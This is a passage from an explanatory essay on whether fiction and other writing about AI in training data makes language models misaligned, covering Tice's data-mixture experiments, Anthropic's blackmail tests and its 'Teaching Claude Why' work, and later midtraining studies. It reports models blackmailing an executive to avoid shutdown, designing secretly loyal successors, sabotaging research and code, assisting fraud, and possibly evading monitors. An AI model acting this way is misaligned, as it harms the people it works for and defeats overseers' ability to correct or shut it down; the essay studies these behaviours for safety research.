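- ordinary text, mostly from the web, including whatever people had written about AI
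- the same text with nearly everything about AI filtered out
- ordinary text plus invented documents in which AIs behave badly
- ordinary text plus invented documents in which AIs behave well

The invented documents made up about 1 percent of the text in the last two mixtures. They were written as research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots.

The team then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one acceptable and one misaligned action. In one question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The invented documents covered the same situations as 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they tested whether any effect spread to new situations.

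The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column gives results on matched questions after post-training, when the team also told each model to be helpful, honest and harmless. The bottom two rows come from a follow-up in which the team added bad examples only towards the end of initial training.

| Training text | Matched questions | Unmatched questions | Matched, after post-training |
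|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Bad examples added in the last tenth | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Bad examples added at the very end | 74% | 68% | 43% |

Before post-training, filtering out AI text reduced misaligned choices, and adding good examples reduced them much more. Both effects carried over to the unmatched questions, so the models had not just memorised answers. Adding bad examples throughout had a much weaker effect, raising the rate of misaligned choices by six points on matched questions and not at all on the others.

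A model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned action half the time. The model trained on ordinary text chose it 45 percent of the time, which is little better than chance, and the model given bad examples throughout chose it about half the time. Only the models given the bad examples late clearly favoured the misaligned action.

After post-training, the model with bad examples throughout its training data chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary text (21 percent against 34 percent). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour might make it easier to target in post-training, but they have no firm explanation. Models given bad examples late in training were worse than the ordinary model even after post-training, although they saw only about a tenth as many bad examples.

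Models usually encounter novels mixed in with the rest of their training data, so the examples added throughout training are probably the better guide to the novels' effect. The team could afford to train only one model on each mixture, so some of the differences might not recur in a second run. The questions also measured only which of two answers a model picked, not what it would do with access to email or a company's servers.

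Tice and colleagues also tried stories alone. One set was classic fiction with a friendly AI written in, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. These stories improved the models' answers much less than the invented documents about AIs in high-stakes situations did. The documents had the advantage of closely resembling the test questions, and much of a story's text is about scenery and other characters.

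### The blackmail tests

In 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which an AI system has access to a fictional company's email. The system learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. It can accept the shutdown or threaten to reveal the affair.

Researchers gave language models a goal, a threat and a means of blackmail. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96 percent of runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 percent and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. These figures don't measure how often AI systems blackmail people in ordinary use, and Anthropic said it had not seen the behaviour outside tests.

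The scenario was dramatic partly by design. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), said the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". A scene that policymakers would remember is also likely to resemble scenes in films, so if models copy familiar plots, this scenario was a good way to get them to do so.

### Anthropic's explanation

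Anthropic gave its explanation in May 2026. The short public version, *Teaching Claude why*, attributes the behaviour to initial training on large amounts of text and to post-training that didn't discourage it enough, without naming science fiction as the source. In the longer technical post, also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write that the model "most likely learned these expectations for AIs through science fiction stories".

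Kutasov and colleagues also considered whether safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or whether the behaviour had spread from training in other skills. They rejected both explanations, mainly because further training improved the models' behaviour. They think the main problem was a gap in post-training. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all the safety examples were ordinary chats, whereas in the blackmail test the model reads email and acts on its own. With little training for that situation, the model treated the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and continued it as such stories usually go.

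In a test scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved fairly often when the AI in the scenario was called Claude, and much more often when it had another name. This suggests that safety training had partly tied good behaviour to a character named Claude, and that the model had different expectations for other AIs.

A second test changed the expectations themselves. Kutasov and colleagues had a model write new stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. They trained a model on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these stories before giving it ordinary chat training. The trained model misbehaved significantly less than one trained without the stories, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or similar tests.

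In a larger experiment, the team combined stories with documents discussing the constitution, and the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. The stories contributed some of this improvement. Adding about 12,000 of them to a set of documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories showed an AI handling a difficult conversation calmly, and described its reasons and state of mind. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether those details matter or whether any stories about kind AIs would have the same effect.

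Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test, but the stories are not the only reason. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 directly on scenarios much like the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike those scenarios. From Opus 4.5 onwards, the company stopped training on such scenarios and combined several other methods.

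A score of zero also applies only to the scenarios tested. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code and assisted fraud. The Claude models responsible for that summer's break-ins were released long after Haiku 4.5.

### Fiction's share of the effect

News reports overstated both the certainty of the claim and the role of fiction. The Next Web's headline says Claude learned "by reading stories about evil AI", and Ars Technica titled its article *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). Both reports quote Anthropic's broader phrase, "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", which also covers safety research, news articles and arguments on Reddit.

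The experiments show that documents about AI can improve or worsen a model's behavior, and that new stories can reduce blackmail. Anthropic's claim that old stories caused the blackmail is an inference, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. One of the company's most effective remedies contained no stories about AI villains or heroes. It was a set of conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. Just 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of practice scenarios resembling the test. Since training on advice also reduced blackmail, the success of new stories is weak evidence that old stories caused it.

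Tice's filter doesn't isolate fiction either. It removed documents that named Skynet or HAL 9000, but also any that named OpenAI, Anthropic or various safety organisations, or used terms such as "large language model". It flagged more than 9 percent of the main training text. The fall from 45 to 31 percent therefore measures the effect of removing nearly all writing about AI, plus a lot of unrelated text caught by mistake.

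The clearest case of a model copying a bad AI from a known text involves a research paper. Transformer reports that during Claude 4's training, the model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from one of Anthropic's papers, probably because transcripts from that research had ended up in its training text. Turner has pointed out that the misbehaviour researchers find closely matches what safety writers had predicted online. The writers may have been right, researchers may find what they look for, or the models may have learned the misbehaviour from the predictions.

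Regardless of what they have learned from stories, models may also resist shutdown because it would stop them from reaching their goals, as instrumental convergence predicts. One model in the blackmail test reasoned that being shut down would end its ability to serve American interests, the goal the researchers had given it. This fits the explanation, but a character in a story might reason the same way.

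Researchers could measure how much of what a model learns about AI comes from fiction by training one model without stories about AI and another without research and news about AI. No published experiment seems to have done this. It would be expensive, and sorting the text would be difficult because reviews, fan discussions and news reports retell the same plots.

### Whether the effect lasts in larger models

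OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tests Tice's documents on a much more capable model, similar in size to the company's reasoning model o4-mini. One version of the model was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about misbehaving AIs, and a third on neither. All three then had extensive training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

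On Tice's own questions, the version with good documents still did best and the one with bad documents worst, though the gaps were smaller. On more realistic conversations, these two versions mostly scored about the same. On tests in which the model acted as an agent, the three versions did not differ significantly. In a blackmail test, one of the few exceptions, the version with good documents behaved better than the one with bad documents, but the version with bad documents still did at least as well as the one with neither.

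That last result would be hard to explain if descriptions of bad AIs simply taught models to be bad. OpenAI suggests that documents about misalignment of either kind may make the subject more prominent in the model, so that it later learns good behaviour more easily. This could also account for the odd result in Tice's experiment, but neither team has tested it.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how easily later training overrides what a model has learned from documents. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional shipping world in which dispatchers follow a charter of rules instead of maximising profit. They then gave it 8,192 practice decisions in which the charter and profit favoured the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When the team replaced 164 of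 the practice decisions with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13 percent, although in conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as much as before.

A few relevant examples in post-training can therefore outweigh a huge number of documents, but the documents matter more where post-training leaves a choice open. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values depending on which documents they had been trained on first. This fits Anthropic's view that the trouble lay in a gap in post-training. It also means stories would matter most in situations developers had not anticipated, which are the hardest to test.

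Current models might also be a poor guide to much more capable ones. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's concern that the problem could get much worse once models start classifying themselves as superhuman AIs. People have written plenty about chatbots that help with homework, but superhuman AIs in fiction and research are far more often dangerous.

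### Whether authors should write differently

Some readers told AI Futures Project that publishing *AI 2027*, a scenario about a misaligned AI, could help bring one about. The group's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replies that anything they write is "a drop in the ocean" of training text, and argues that post-training matters more. Claude, for instance, seems to share its developer's interest in animal welfare, although most people who write on the internet care less about it.

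The writers have an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the first argument is strong when applied to any single author. It is weaker for the whole genre, since thousands of stories together might matter even if one does not. The second argument is less secure. A reader commented under the post that a model may still fall back on characters from its training text in situations that post-training hasn't covered. Anthropic later gave a very similar explanation of the blackmail.

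Even if the whole genre did have an effect, asking novelists to change would be a poor remedy. The old books, and decades of discussion about them, would still exist. Writers would also have to give up stories that help people think about real dangers, as *Colossus* does. It is also unclear what they should write instead. The Hyperion novels contain both treacherous AIs and AIs that side with people, and nobody knows which a model would learn more from.

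Developers can do much more, because they choose the training text and control any later training. They could leave out stories about hostile AIs, or label them as bad examples so that the model learns to treat them differently. They could also add examples of AIs behaving well, which worked better than filtering in Tice's experiment and lowered average scores on tests of general ability by only two to four percentage points. In post-training, they could reward good conduct directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that rewarding a model for good conduct in realistic situations also improved its behaviour in areas the training didn't cover.

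Safety researchers have more reason than novelists to be careful about what they publish. A research paper may explain how a particular company monitors its models, which a novel rarely does, and a model that has learned the method could be better at evading it. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, quoted by Transformer, argues for filtering discussions of security measures out of training data, so that a misaligned model would have to work out how to evade them and might make mistakes that expose it. Researchers can help by keeping detailed transcripts out of training data where possible, although blocking web crawlers is not completely reliable.

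Writing more stories about friendly AIs is harmless, and one organisation received a $5,000 grant to explore setting up a publishing house for them. But Anthropic used a language model to produce its 12,000 stories, so developers who want such stories don't need novelists to write them.
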